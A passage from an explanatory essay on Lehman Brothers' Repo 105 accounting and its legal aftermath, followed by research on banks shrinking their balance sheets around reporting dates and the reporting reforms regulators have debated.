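New York's case was the only one that law enforcement had brought over Lehman's collapse, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2015). Andrew Cuomo, then the state's attorney general, sued Ernst & Young in December 2010 under the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law. He called Repo 105 "a house-of-cards business model designed to hide billions in liabilities", according to Fortune's *Cuomo sues Ernst & Young* (2010). The state wanted the fees that Ernst & Young had earned from Lehman since 2001 and damages for investors. Fortune's *Ernst & Young settles with NY for $10 million over Lehman auditing* (2015) puts those fees at $150 million,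 while Accounting Today's *Ernst & Young Will Pay $10 Million to End N.Y. Lehman Suit* reports that the state sought as much as $125 million in court filings. Eric Schneiderman, Cuomo's successor, settled for $10 million. He said that auditors "will be held accountable when they violate the law". The firm replied, correctly, that there had been "no findings of wrongdoing", since the case ended before any court had ruled on its conduct.

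In Britain, the Accountancy and Actuarial Discipline Board, the disciplinary arm of the Financial Reporting Council, began investigating Ernst & Young's audit of LBIE in June 2010, including its treatment of Repo 105. Investigators read audit files and e-mails and interviewed the audit team and former LBIE staff, according to Accountancy Age's *E&Y cleared in Lehman Brothers investigation* (2012). The board closed the case in June 2012 because there was "no realistic prospect" that a tribunal would find against the firm. A separate British investigation into Ernst & Young's report on whether LBIE had followed the rules for protecting clients' money ended without action on 29 January 2013, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *Outcome of investigation* (2013). Neither decision covered the American firm's audit of the parent company.

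### Why nobody was charged

Federal prosecutors and the SEC investigated Lehman's executives and charged none of them. The fullest account is a 2013 New York Times investigation, reprinted in the South China Morning Post as *Too big to jail?*. The prosecutors lost interest soon after Valukas reported in March 2010. They had concluded that Repo 105 had nothing to do with Lehman's failure and that an accounting rule technically allowed it. They also doubted that they could prove intent to mislead, because the London law firm Linklaters had approved the trades. Linklaters had approved much less than that suggests, but a prosecutor has to prove what executives believed, and an executive who wrongly thought that lawyers and auditors had cleared everything has a real defence.

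The SEC needed less proof for a civil case. Its eight-person team reviewed more than 15 million documents, interviewed about three dozen witnesses, and in early 2011 agreed unanimously to stop. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the agency, told George Canellos, the official in charge, "I don't get it", and had him keep investigating. Canellos's team argued that Fuld had not known about the questionable accounting, although another executive had testified that he had. It also argued that Lehman's failure to disclose Repo 105 was not material. *SEC Flacks Paint Lehman’s Looters as the Victims of a “Political” SEC* (Black, 2013) quotes the team's reasoning that Lehman's leverage was trending downward with or without Repo 105.

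The adjusted ratios support that for the direction of Lehman's leverage, but not for its level. Senior SEC accountants and the head of its corporate disclosure unit questioned the conclusion. The team also feared losing in court, according to the New Zealand Herald, and considered the rare step of publishing a report of its findings without penalties. Schapiro and others rejected Canellos's draft because they thought it was too sympathetic to Lehman.

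In May 2012, Fox Business' *SEC Unlikely to File Charges in Lehman Case* quoted a leaked memo in which SEC staff wrote that they had finished investigating and would probably not recommend charges. The SEC had not officially announced the decision by the time of the 2013 investigation.

No court decided after a trial whether SFAS 140 permitted Lehman's accounting, whether the filings were materially misleading, whether Fuld knew, or whether Ernst & Young was negligent. Valukas's findings remain the most thorough answer, but neither the executives nor the auditor could cross-examine his witnesses before a judge.

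### What the outcomes mean for deterrence

Critics blamed the decision on a lack of will. In HuffPost's *SEC Giving Up On Lehman Probe, Won't Recommend Any Action*, Arthur Wilmarth, a banking law professor, called the prospect of no penalties for senior officers part of a "highly regrettable pattern" since 2008. Columbia Journalism Review's *Another DealBook access special* found the SEC's inaction inexplicable even given the New York Times article, which it considered sympathetic to the agency. ProPublica's *The Rise of Corporate Impunity* contrasts the years after 2008 with the savings-and-loan scandals of the 1980s, after which authorities prosecuted 1,100 people.

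The Daily Signal disagrees, arguing that bankruptcy "does not automatically equate with criminal behavior". It points out that the investigators had strong career reasons to bring a case but found little to support one. The SEC was not generally reluctant to pursue individuals. It had brought civil cases against 66 senior officers over the financial crisis, and by one Stanford count it declined to charge individual employees in only 7 per cent of its securities fraud cases.

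Those who defend the lack of criminal charges have the better argument, because prosecutors would have had to show intent to deceive in a practice that the auditor had accepted and a law firm had partly endorsed. The SEC's civil case was much stronger, and the agency's own disclosure specialists doubted the reason for dropping it. Even if the SEC had lost, the case would have produced a ruling on whether a company may use an accounting rule to hide debt for a week without telling investors.

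Ernst & Young's payments were probably too small to deter other auditors. They totaled $109 million, less than either estimate of its fees from Lehman, though its legal costs must have been large. It also paid only because Lehman went bankrupt and an examiner with access to the firm's records published what he found. The chance of both is small, so the expected cost to an auditor deciding whether to question a profitable client is much lower.

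The outcome benefits executives who stay away from the details. Fuld's best defense was his claim that he had not known about Repo 105, which the SEC's team accepted. Callan and Lowitt, who signed the filings, could say that others had handled Repo 105 and that professionals had cleared it. Kelly had raised his concerns with both of them, but mostly in conversations that they remembered differently or not at all.

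## Do banks still shrink their balance sheets on reporting dates?

Large banks still shrink their balance sheets before reporting dates, but researchers describe a simpler method than Lehman's, in which banks leave some of their short-term borrowing unrenewed in the last days of a quarter and borrow again soon afterwards. Economists call this window dressing, which means changing a position around a reporting date to make the reported figure look better than usual. Researchers have used the records of individual repo trades that central banks now collect to measure how far banks shrink and to work out why.

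### Repaying a debt or relabelling it

Suppose a bank has €500 billion of assets and funds €20 billion of them with one-week repos. It repays the loans on 30 March, has €480 billion of assets on 31 March and borrows the €20 billion again in April. Its balance sheet for 31 March is correct and misleads only readers who assume that day is typical. Lehman's balance sheets were misleading even about the reporting date, because they left out a debt.

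Actually shrinking is also more disruptive, because the bank has to give up the funds and whatever it had bought or lent with them, and it may have to turn clients away. With Repo 105, Lehman kept borrowing as much as before and paid slightly more interest.

In 2018 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which provides banking and research to central banks, reported in *The financial sector* that banks' repos fell sharply at quarter-ends. The press has sometimes confused this practice with Repo 105. *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt*, an American Banker article, compared the BIS findings with Lehman's conduct. The timing is similar, but the banks in the BIS data were closing their repos, not recording them as sales as Lehman did with Repo 105.

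At quarter-ends, euro area banks replace part of their dollar repos with foreign exchange swaps, in which they exchange another currency for dollars and agree to reverse the exchange later. They must still return the dollars, but only about 1 per cent of a swap counts towards the exposure regulators use to calculate a bank's leverage.

Public evidence that other banks relabelled repos as sales between 2007 and 2010 is limited. By 2008, Lehman's staff believed its main rivals had stopped using such trades. In 2010, after the SEC had questioned large financial firms about their repos, Bank of America and Citigroup acknowledged wrongly recording some as sales. Both described these as immaterial errors. Neither bank went bankrupt, so no examiner read its e-mails, as Valukas read Lehman's, to find out whether anyone had planned the entries around quarter-ends.

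### What 36 euro area banks did

After the crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a leverage ratio that divides a bank's capital by its total exposure. Unlike with Lehman's ratio, a higher figure is safer, and the minimum is 3 per cent. Banks in the European Union began to publish the Basel ratio in 2015, calculating it from their balance sheets on the last day of the quarter.

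Repos are the easiest positions to cut, especially those in a matched book. Before the quarter closes, a bank can let some of its loans to clients end and use the cash to repay its own repos. This shrinks both sides of its balance sheet but leaves its capital unchanged, so its leverage ratio rises.

Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, using confidential European Central Bank (ECB) records of trades by 36 large banks from September 2016 to June 2021. The records give the size, interest rate, length, collateral and counterparty of each trade. Accounting rules can let a bank offset what it has lent to a client against what it has borrowed from the same client for the same period. The researchers applied the same offsets to estimate the repos on each bank's balance sheet every day. Most research on banks uses quarter-end reports instead,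 according to *Money Market Fund Reform and Arbitrage Capital*, a study of daily US data. Those reports can't show how much banks shrink, because they cover only the days on which banks have already shrunk.

At an ordinary quarter-end, the 36 banks had about €66 billion less in repos on their balance sheets than usual, a fall of 12.5 per cent. At year-end the fall was €132 billion, or 25 per cent, Bassi and colleagues report in a shorter version of the study. Volumes began to drop three or four trading days before a quarter-end and took around ten trading days to recover. Before a year-end they began to drop about six trading days ahead, and they took more than 28 to recover.

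Volume could fall at the end of a quarter because lenders such as money funds or companies hold on to their cash, even if banks still want to borrow. To separate this explanation from banks choosing to borrow less, Bassi and colleagues first looked at the length of the loans. A one-week repo made three days before the quarter ends will still be on the bank's books on the last day, but an overnight repo will not. A bank that wants to look smaller should therefore cut its one-week repos and leave the overnight ones alone.

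Banks cut back on repos that would still have been open on the reporting date. Over the four trading days before that date, the average bank's one-week repos against a given country's bonds fell by €56 million, or about 18 per cent, while its overnight repos stayed the same. The two kinds of repo did not differ in this way on days when neither would have lasted until the reporting date.

This ties the fall to the reporting date, but it doesn't quite settle whether the banks or their lenders caused it, since a lender who wanted cash for its own accounts would also avoid a loan that ran past that date. Interest rates are better evidence. If lenders had withdrawn, the banks would have had to compete for the remaining cash, and repo rates would have risen. Instead, average rates fell by about 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at quarter-ends and by about 97 at year-ends, because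 lenders were offering more cash than the banks wanted.

The banks also cut their repos with the central bank and with clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in many trades. The central bank has no reason to lend less on reporting dates. European rules push clearing houses to put their cash into safe assets around these dates, so if anything they should have lent more. Together with the fall in rates, this is strong evidence that the banks chose to cut their repos.

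The banks' reasons are harder to establish. Those with leverage ratios below the median cut their repos by €1.7 billion more than the others at a quarter-end, and by a further €2.3 billion at a year-end. These are large amounts compared with an average repo book of €15.8 billion. In September 2020 the ECB eased the pressure on the leverage ratio by letting banks exclude their central bank reserves from it. Before the change, banks with low ratios shrank more at quarter-ends than the rest, and afterwards they didn't. The later period is short, though, and contains only one year-end. The researchers detected no effect from an earlier exemption for French banks, which followed a court ruling in July 2018, but it was large enough to matter for only one bank.

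The average bank gained little from shrinking its balance sheet on reporting dates. It had €521 billion of assets and a leverage ratio of 5.27 per cent, and cutting its repos by €2 billion would have raised the ratio to only about 5.29 per cent. Some banks gained much more. According to the ECB blog post *Closing the blinds on banks' window dressing* (2024), the ratio at the end of the quarter differed from the quarter's average by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at several banks and by 0.9 at one, which is nearly a third of the 3 per cent minimum.

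### Snapshots against averages

Countries applied the same leverage ratio differently, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on how reporting affects behaviour. The euro area and Switzerland used snapshot reporting, which takes the value on the last day of the quarter. The United States and the United Kingdom used averaged reporting, which takes the mean over a period.

The BIS compared euro area, Swiss, American and British banks using the dollar repos they obtained from US money market funds. From early 2015, when banks began to disclose the leverage ratio, the year-end drop in this borrowing at major euro area banks grew from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion. Swiss banks showed a similar pattern. American and British banks also cut their borrowing, but by less.

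The $145 billion swing had a larger effect on the market than on the banks' reported ratios. It was about 1.4 per cent of the sampled banks' total exposure. By comparison, the $50 billion that Lehman removed would have been about 6 per cent of the total assets of the simplified Lehman described earlier.

At quarter-ends, the money funds placed more cash with the Federal Reserve through its overnight deposit facility. They apparently still wanted to lend, but the banks did not want to borrow. The BIS tested this less closely than Bassi and colleagues did, and its data covered only one kind of lender.

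Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, had already found that non-US banks with relatively low capital ratios removed an average of $170 billion from the triparty market before each quarter-end, about a tenth of the total. Lehman had done much of its borrowing in the same market. Bassi and colleagues note that the main participants were European and Japanese banks, which had to report only quarter-end ratios.

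Countries also differ in ways other than their reporting rules. Dollar repos are part of an American bank's home business, while a French or Swiss bank may treat them as a sideline that it can easily drop for a few days. So some of the difference between the groups might have existed under any reporting rule, but this would not explain why the swings grew after disclosure began in 2015.

American banks' leverage ratio is an average, but regulators set part of their capital requirement using year-end figures, including the size of their derivatives business. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, plotted repos and derivatives for the Basel Committee. At euro area banks, both fell sharply at year-ends. At American banks, the striking falls were in derivatives. American banks therefore seem to have shrunk most in the business that regulators measured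 on a single day.

Averaged reporting did not end window dressing even for repos. Bassi and colleagues summarise work by Reghezza and others (2022), who concluded that averaging had removed the leverage ratio's incentive for American banking groups to window dress. Some continued anyway, apparently to reduce their deposit insurance premiums.

Averaging may also reduce liquidity in the repo market. According to the same summary, Kotidis and van Horen (2018) studied a change in how the United Kingdom measured and reported the ratio, and found that dealers more tightly constrained by it then provided less repo liquidity. A bank that can't meet the ratio by shrinking only on the reporting date may choose to do less repo business throughout the period.

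### The score that sets extra capital

Regulators require the most important international banks to hold additional capital because their failure would do more damage. The Basel Committee scores each bank's importance and calls banks above a certain score global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The score combines 13 indicators, including total exposure, payments handled and the face value of privately traded derivatives. Most of the figures are for the last day of the bank's financial year.

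The committee calculates a bank's score by taking its share of the worldwide total for each indicator, multiplying each share by a weight, and adding up the results in basis points. A bank that scores 130 becomes a G-SIB and must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Every further 100 points adds half a percentage point, except for the step into the top bucket, which adds a whole one. A bank with €400 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €2 billion of capital if its score rose from 229 to 230.

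Cutting derivatives for one day can be worthwhile, but only for a bank near a threshold. Suppose a bank has 8 per cent of the world's privately traded derivatives. The indicator has a weight of 6.67 per cent, so these derivatives add about 53 points to the bank's score. If the bank cuts them by a fifth and nobody else does, its share falls to 6.5 per cent and its score falls by about 10 points. A bank 5 points above a threshold could save billions in capital this way, but a bank 50 points above it would gain nothing.

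Naylor and his co-authors built their test on this difference. They had quarterly figures from 2010 to mid-2022 for 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions, which together held 97 per cent of the world's privately traded derivatives. Fifteen of the banks had scores up to 40 points below a threshold in most years. The other 55 were above a threshold or far from one. A drop in client trading in December should affect both groups, and so should most other rules that use year-end figures. If only the first group began to shrink more once the extra capital requirement took effect in 2016, the score is the most likely explanation.

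Before 2016 both groups cut their derivatives by about 5 per cent at year-ends. Afterwards the group just below the thresholds made increasingly large cuts, which passed 20 per cent in 2019, while the other group's cuts stayed about the same. After controlling for size, type of business, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate that the score caused a further fall of 8 percentage points. They multiply this by the €351 trillion of derivatives that the 15 banks held and conclude that the rule removes about €30 trillion every year-end, or 5 per cent of the world total.

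The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The €30 trillion figure assumes that every bank shrank by the same percentage as the average bank, although the largest banks hold far more than the others. The raw totals fell by several trillion euros at year-ends in the euro area and in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a global figure that large. The paper's formula for window dressing also adds the fall from the quarter before the year-end to the fall relative to the quarter after, without halving the sum. A bank that went from 100 to 90 and back to 100 would score 20 per cent instead of 10. This is probably a misprint, because a note on the data fits the ordinary percentage, but if the formula was used as printed, the estimate would be about twice the real fall.

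The grouping may also exaggerate the effect. A bank that cuts its derivatives heavily at year-end is more likely to finish just below a threshold, so the group may partly consist of banks that had already window dressed successfully. But banks have little reason to gather just below a threshold unless the score matters to them. The authors point to a bias in the opposite direction, because some of the 15 banks were not near a threshold in every year. In 2020 and 2021, the gap between the groups was smaller, at about 5 points, and no longer statistically significant.

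The evidence on repos is weaker. Naylor and his co-authors estimate an additional fall of 13 percentage points for the 15 banks, but it is only marginally significant, perhaps because quarterly figures are too coarse to capture loans that last a few days. The daily data of Bassi and colleagues fit the same explanation. G-SIBs near a threshold cut their one-week repos before year-ends but not before other quarter-ends, while those further away did not make the year-end cut. That comparison involves only six banks. Eight of the nine G-SIBs in the full sample also had leverage ratios below the median, so it is hard to separate the two incentives.

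Pliszka and Schlam's more recent *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, written for Germany's central bank, examined large international banks over eight years. G-SIBs reduced their exposures about twice as strongly as other banks at year-end and rebuilt them more strongly in the new year. The effect was greatest for banks close to a threshold that would change their capital requirement and for those already subject to a high one. G-SIBs tend to have larger trading businesses than other banks, so comparing the two groups is weaker evidence of a cause than comparing banks near and far from a threshold.

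The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2024), which represents large banks, calls the possibility that banks manipulate their scores "remote", arguing that the score is relative and only weakly correlated with the individual indicators. It asks for further study. The IIF is partly right about relative scores, since nobody's score would change if every bank cut every indicator by a tenth. But banks don't shrink equally, and the ones that shrink most push up the shares of the rest. In the example above, every other bank's share of derivatives rises by about 1.6 per cent although none has done more business.

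The ECB estimates that the scores used to identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) are up to 15 per cent lower at year-end than at other times of the year. It also estimates that window dressing allowed up to 13 banks to reduce their capital requirements between 2014 and 2020, and that three of them avoided the G-SIB label. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) add in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* that the practice can distort the ranking of banks as well as understate their importance. A bank that does not window dress may therefore have to hold too much capital while its competitors hold too little.

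### What it does to everyone else

When banks withdraw from the repo market for a few days, their clients have to go elsewhere. Euro area lenders of cash earn less. A pension fund that lends €1 billion for a week at 97 basis points below the normal rate earns roughly €190,000 less. BIS warns that borrowers who must trade at quarter-ends may find it harder to do so. In the United States, repo rates became more volatile around quarter-ends, even though the Federal Reserve's facility gave lenders another place to put their cash.

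Repos have become more important to the financial system since Lehman's day. According to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2017), unsecured lending in the euro area declined significantly between 2003 and 2017, while the share of secured lending rose. Central banks steer the economy partly through repo rates, so sudden movements unrelated to policy complicate their work. Munyan found that the quarter-end withdrawals also affected money funds and the market for US agency bonds. The average withdrawal was more than twice the $76 billion by which the triparty market shrank during the 2008 turmoil. The withdrawals were less serious than their size suggests, because the banks had planned them and came back within days, which lenders could not count on in 2008.

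Some of the shrinking is harmless. Companies and funds do less business in late December, and earlier studies of American banks disagreed about how much of the pattern the banks themselves caused. Banks also cancel offsetting derivatives, a process called compression, which reduces the face value of their contracts without changing their risk much. Compression may explain part of a fall, but compression alone can't explain a total that recovers in the following quarter. The repos in a matched book also carry little risk, and lenders know the dates in advance and can arrange to put their cash elsewhere.

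These points are a better defense of the shrinking than of the reported figure. The leverage ratio is designed to ignore how risky each asset is, as a safeguard in case regulators misjudge the risks. A bank that closes safe positions for the reporting date has lower leverage on that day than during the rest of the quarter. The BIS observed that such a bank might meet its requirement only four times a year. But its creditors need the capital whenever it gets into trouble. Lehman, for example, filed for bankruptcy two weeks after its third quarter ended.

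## Which reporting rules make timing harder?

Working out how much a bank usually owes requires figures for ordinary days as well as reporting dates. Those figures would have fixed only one of two faults in Lehman's quarter-end balance sheets. Each balance sheet described a single day for which the firm had prepared, and each recorded tens of billions of dollars of borrowing as sales. An average over the quarter can correct for the choice of day, but not for a loan that the firm records as a sale every day.

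Quarter-end window dressing and recording repos as sales can each occur without the other. Euro area banks that repay their repos before a reporting date publish accurate accounts, but for an untypical day. A firm that recorded $50 billion of repos as sales all year would show no quarter-end spike, and the average of its daily balance sheets would still leave out $50 billion of debt.

### Recording the loans as loans

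In 2011 the FASB ended the accounting treatment Lehman had used. According to FASB's *Transfers and Servicing* (2011), people in the capital markets had questioned during the crisis whether the collateral guidance that Lehman's 5 per cent haircut relied on was necessary or useful.

According to Kroll's *FASB Amends Accounting for Repurchase Agreements*, the Board removed from the test the requirement that the seller be able to buy the assets back even if the buyer defaults, along with the guidance on how much collateral is enough. An agreement that both entitles and obliges a firm to buy its bonds back before they mature now normally counts as a loan, whatever the haircut.

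That would have defeated Repo 105. The firm in the earlier accounting example would have reported $500 of assets and leverage of 25, instead of $400 and 20. The Linklaters letter would not have helped, because a seller has to meet all three conditions for a sale, and an opinion on English law has no bearing on effective control.

Repos that end on the day the bond matures could still count as sales, a smaller gap that the FASB closed in June 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2014). The FASB also required firms to disclose deals that are economically similar to repos, in which the seller keeps substantially all of the gains and losses on the assets. For example, a firm might sell a bond outright and sign a separate contract that passes the bond's returns back to it. The firm might still record a sale, but readers of its accounts would learn about the deal.

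Neither change affects timing. Lehman's Repo 105 bonds were mostly easy to sell, so under the new rules it could have sold them just before the quarter closed and bought them back a week later. It would have paid dealers' margins on about $100 billion of trades and risked price changes in between, but its balance sheet for the last day would have been correct.

### What an average would have shown

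In December 2007, Michael McGarvey of Lehman wrote, "We only focus on meeting our quarter end balance sheet targets." He explained that the firm did not publish its other month-end balance sheets and did not want traders spending money to shrink them.

Valukas gives the Repo 105 balance on 21 dates between 29 February and 30 May 2008. If the balance moved in a straight line between those dates, it averaged roughly $26 billion over the quarter, compared with $50.4 billion on the last day. The average is an estimate because some of the dates are up to two weeks apart. If the rises and falls in the three longest gaps happened on the earliest or latest possible day, the average would change by about $3 billion at most.

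The table shows how different reporting rules would have affected Lehman's figures for that quarter if it had kept recording the trades as sales. This assumes that its other assets and debts stayed constant.

| Figure Lehman publishes | Repo 105 left out ($ billion) | Exposed, compared with the last-day figure ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of the quarter | 50.4 | 0 |
| Daily average | about 26 | about 24 |
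| Highest daily total | about 13 | about 38 |

A report based on averages would have exposed about half of the missing amount, and the rest would have stayed hidden as sales. Lehman reported net leverage of 12.1 for the end of May. Counting all of the Repo 105 assets raises it to 13.9, and an averaged figure would have been about 13.0.

Reporting the maximum does better because the highest total would fall on the day when Lehman was using Repo 105 least. But that result depends heavily on an odd balance of $12.75 billion on 14 March, less than half the previous day's. Without it, the maximum would have exposed about $32 billion. Like the last-day rule, a maximum also lets one unusual day determine the reported figure, but it can overstate a bank's usual total where the last-day rule can understate it. For example, a bank that took on a large client trade for one afternoon would appear to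 carry it all the time.

Averages, however, can hide real improvement. Lehman did reduce its net assets that quarter, by nearly $70 billion from one quarter-end to the next (Callan's first figure was about $60 billion), and an average would have hidden part of that reduction. An investor in June 2008 needed to know both what Lehman owed at the end of May and what it had usually owed since February. Publishing the two figures side by side gives investors both facts and shows the gap between them.

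### What it would have cost to beat the average

Lehman could have responded to averaging by using Repo 105 all quarter. Its internal repo manual gives a formula for interest that also works for the extra cost of such a trade:

cost = amount × extra rate × days ÷ 360

If Lehman had paid an extra 0.1 per cent a year to remove $25 billion from its balance sheet, ten days would have cost about $0.7 million and the full 91-day quarter about $6.3 million. The rate is an assumption, because Valukas could not measure the true difference. Reporting quarterly averages would therefore raise the cost about ninefold, but $6.3 million is less than 1 per cent of the $750 million that Callan expected to lose on real sales. Lehman would also have had to fund the larger haircut. If that meant raising an extra $750 million at three percentage points above the repo rate, both costs would roughly double but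 still be small.

Reporting an average over the quarter would have made Repo 105 harder to use, mostly because Lehman might not have been able to borrow enough this way. It depended on a few banks that limited how much they would lend, and it was still negotiating a higher limit with Mizuho the day before the February quarter closed. Banks that would lend over a quarter-end might not have lent for three months. Price was also an obstacle, though probably not the main one. Mitchell King, who ran the desk that traded US agency bonds, wrote in December 2007 that some counterparties charged so much that Lehman could not keep the trades "for any longer than necessary".

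Lehman's internal rules offer some evidence of how people respond to a limit based on an average. The finance department told staff to keep the month-end balance within 120 per cent of the month's daily average. In October 2007 one employee pointed out that positions financed for at least a month would raise the average, so there was effectively no cap. On 2 May 2008 Kieran Higgins, a senior trader, wrote that because of the rule his business had begun its quarter-end trades several weeks early, though this had "a real cost". The firm broke the rule anyway, but these employees had worked out how to satisfy it without using less Repo 105 on the reporting date.

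Averaging works much better against a bank that actually shrinks. The formula applies to such a bank too, with the margin on the lost business as the extra rate, but the bank also has to turn clients away for as long as it wants to look small. If it does so all year, it really is smaller, which is the purpose of the rule. With Repo 105, Lehman could have looked small all year while owing as much as before.

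### Averages in company filings

Later in 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule, *Short-Term Borrowings Disclosure*, that would have required all companies that publish a management discussion to report the average and maximum of their short-term borrowings, most of them every quarter. At the time, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn, only bank holding companies, which did not include Lehman, had to report these figures, and only once a year.

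The proposal also covered companies other than banks. One of the SEC's examples is a retailer that borrows to stock its shops and repays the loan by year-end, after selling the goods. Its year-end balance sheet shows little debt, although the business could not run without the loan. According to Mondaq's *SEC votes to propose new rules and publish interpretive guidance*, financial companies would have had to report the largest amount outstanding at the end of any day, while other companies could have reported the largest month-end amount. A month-end maximum takes less work to compile, but a company can keep it low by repaying its loans at the end of each month.

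The proposal covered only debts on the balance sheet, so the new figures would not have included Repo 105. But Lehman had used the cash from Repo 105 to repay ordinary repos just before each quarter-end. If nothing else had changed, its average short-term borrowing for the spring of 2008 would have been about $24 billion higher than the closing figure. Under the proposal, Lehman would have had to explain any material difference between the two. It could have blamed client demand, but that would have been a specific false statement, which is easier to prosecute than silence.

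Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, supported the rule, arguing that pressure from creditors will not come only at the end of a quarter. Ernst & Young also commented on it. The SEC seems never to have adopted the rule, which its website still listed as proposed in April 2026.

The delay also affected the FASB's disclosure rules. According to Deloitte's *FASB Votes to Finalize Repurchase Agreements Project*, when the FASB finished its 2011 change, several members thought firms should say more about the risks of their repos but preferred to wait until the SEC had completed its own project. The FASB added some disclosures in 2014, including more detail on the collateral behind repos, but investors in most US companies still have no general right to see average borrowing beside the closing figure.

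### Averages in the rules for banks

The Basel Committee's leverage ratio allowed either a quarter-end figure or an average of daily or month-end exposures, according to *Basel Committee proposes revisions to leverage ratio disclosure requirements*, on Mondaq. The United States chose a daily average for on-balance-sheet assets, which removes most of the gain from shrinking the balance sheet for a few days at quarter-end.

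In October 2018 the Basel Committee said that window dressing was unacceptable. Two months later it proposed that large international banks disclose daily averages for repos, derivatives and central bank reserves, as ABA Banking Journal (2018) reported. The World Council of Credit Unions (2019) objected that daily averages could be a disproportionate burden for small, simple institutions and asked the Committee to make the averages optional.

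The final rule, set out in the Basel Committee's *Revisions to leverage ratio disclosure requirements* (2019), requires banks to publish their leverage ratio twice, once using the quarter-end value of repos and similar trades and once using the daily average. It is part of the version of the leverage standard that took effect on 1 January 2022. Unlike the earlier proposal, it doesn't cover derivatives or reserves. Because it leaves out derivatives, banks can get round it with the foreign exchange swaps they already use at quarter-ends.

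The change also depends on readers acting on the difference, and they may not. Giles Edwards of the rating agency S&P told Retail Banker International that small changes in ratios do not affect the agency's view of a bank's fundamental strength. Supervisors have more reason to care. In the European Union, large banks report both quarterly averages and the daily amounts of their repos, and in December 2023 the ECB raised the leverage requirements of several banks, partly because their ratios varied so much around reporting dates. ECB staff discussed the decision in a blog post but did not say how much of the increase was due to the timing.

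### The dispute over systemic scores

The score that decides a large bank's extra capital still uses year-end figures for most of its indicators. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (March 2024) proposed replacing them with yearly averages of daily, month-end or quarter-end values. The Committee preferred daily values because it believed they would remove any incentive to window dress.

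Each bank would still report once a year, sending only the finished averages, with a lower-frequency average as a check. Reporting of payments, underwriting and trading volume would not change, because banks already report these as full-year totals. The Committee planned to start on 1 January 2027, after a year in which banks reported both kinds of figure.

Most of the banks' associations opposed the daily option. The International Banking Federation (2024) rejected daily and monthly averages because of their cost and recommended quarterly averages from existing reports, with supervisors talking to any bank that raised concerns. The Canadian Bankers Association complained in *CBA Comments on BCBS Consultative Document Global systemically important banks* (2024) that regulators had already required many new data points, particularly daily averages, for the end-2023 exercise. It also preferred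 quarter-end averages. The complaint about cost is reasonable, but it also means that banks had already paid part of the cost before the consultation closed.

An average of quarter-end figures would be much easier to manipulate than a daily average. If a bank gave up an annual margin of 0.1 per cent on $25 billion for ten days around each reporting date, lowering its year-end figure would cost $0.7 million a year, lowering four quarter-end figures $2.8 million and lowering twelve month-end figures $8.3 million. To lower a daily average by as much, the bank would have to stay smaller all year, at a cost of about $25 million. Many banks already bear the cost of shrinking at quarter-ends because of the leverage ratio. If the 36 euro area banks described earlier went on cutting their repos by 12.5 per cent at ordinary quarter-ends and 25 per cent at year-end, an average of the four dates would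 still be about 16 per cent too low.

GFMA, IIF and ISDA (2024), which represent large banks and derivatives dealers, also doubted that the proposal rested on robust evidence of window dressing. The European Banking Federation (2024) said that the Committee's study had treated every year-end change as window dressing, although hedge funds and asset managers also reduce their positions in December and year-end costs affect prices. It added that most privately traded derivatives are long-term contracts and so cannot be window dressed.

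The study allowed for the season by comparing banks near a capital threshold with others over the same quiet December. The point about long-term contracts is stronger for any single contract than for the total, which fell by more than 20 per cent at the banks near a threshold in 2019. Banks can close contracts early or let short ones run out. The federation's stronger objection was that the evidence did not cover every indicator to which the Committee wanted to apply averages. The Committee replied that if only some indicators used daily averages, banks would have more reason to adjust the others.

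Not all banks objected. The World Savings and Retail Banking Institute (2024), whose members are savings and retail banks, welcomed the proposal's attention to window dressing, as one would expect if the practice shifts capital requirements from banks that do it to banks that don't.

Risk.net's *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* describes how averaging could calm the year-end repo market but reduce the balance sheet that banks offer their clients. A bank that can no longer return to its normal size in January might stay small. This seems a fair tradeoff if the bank had too little capital for the business it was doing, but pension funds and other clients would notice the reduction in ordinary weeks.

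The Committee's consultation has closed, but American banks were still waiting for its decision in June 2026. The Federal Reserve (2023) had already proposed using averages in its own version of the score, and the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed them again in March, with comments due by 18 June. SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a joint letter from US industry groups, asks the Fed to average monthly rather than daily figures for derivatives. The groups argue that daily figures overstate derivatives in the weeks before banks cancel offsetting contracts. That is a fair criticism of face value as a measure, but with monthly figures banks would also know the 12 days a year by which they had to finish cancelling.

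### Surprise dates and trade records

A regulator could also choose a reporting date after it has passed, so that the firm could not prepare for it. Estimated Repo 105 balances exceeded $40 billion on only about seven of the 91 days in the spring of 2008, so a random date would have had about a one in thirteen chance of falling on one of them. Over many quarters, random dates give the same result as a daily average, and firms have to compile far fewer figures.

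For a single quarter, though, a balance sheet from a random date can be badly misleading. Lehman's might have left out anywhere from $13 billion to $50 billion of Repo 105. Investors would also find it hard to compare two quarters if one date fell in a quiet week and the other during a panic. The method suits supervisors who watch a bank for years better than investors who have to decide whether to buy its shares in June. A firm could defeat it by learning the date in advance or by recording its loans as sales all the time. The Basel Committee's 2024 paper does not consider random dates.

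Records of individual trades can expose both faults. A list for Mizuho shows Repo 105 trades that ran from 28 May to 4 June 2008, across Lehman's quarter-end, with haircuts starting at 6.5 per cent, more than three times the usual level. Trade records also allow a check that averages of published figures do not. Someone with all such lists could have added up the cash Lehman had borrowed and found that the repo debt on its balance sheet was nearly $50 billion too small.

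This kind of data is expensive to collect and handle because banks have to report thousands of trades in a common format. The records are too sensitive to publish, so investors must rely on supervisors to examine them. Firms can also switch to contracts that the reports do not cover. And supervisors have to know what to look for. They would have compared the totals only if they had wondered whether all of Lehman's repos were on its balance sheet.

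### Notices and resident examiners

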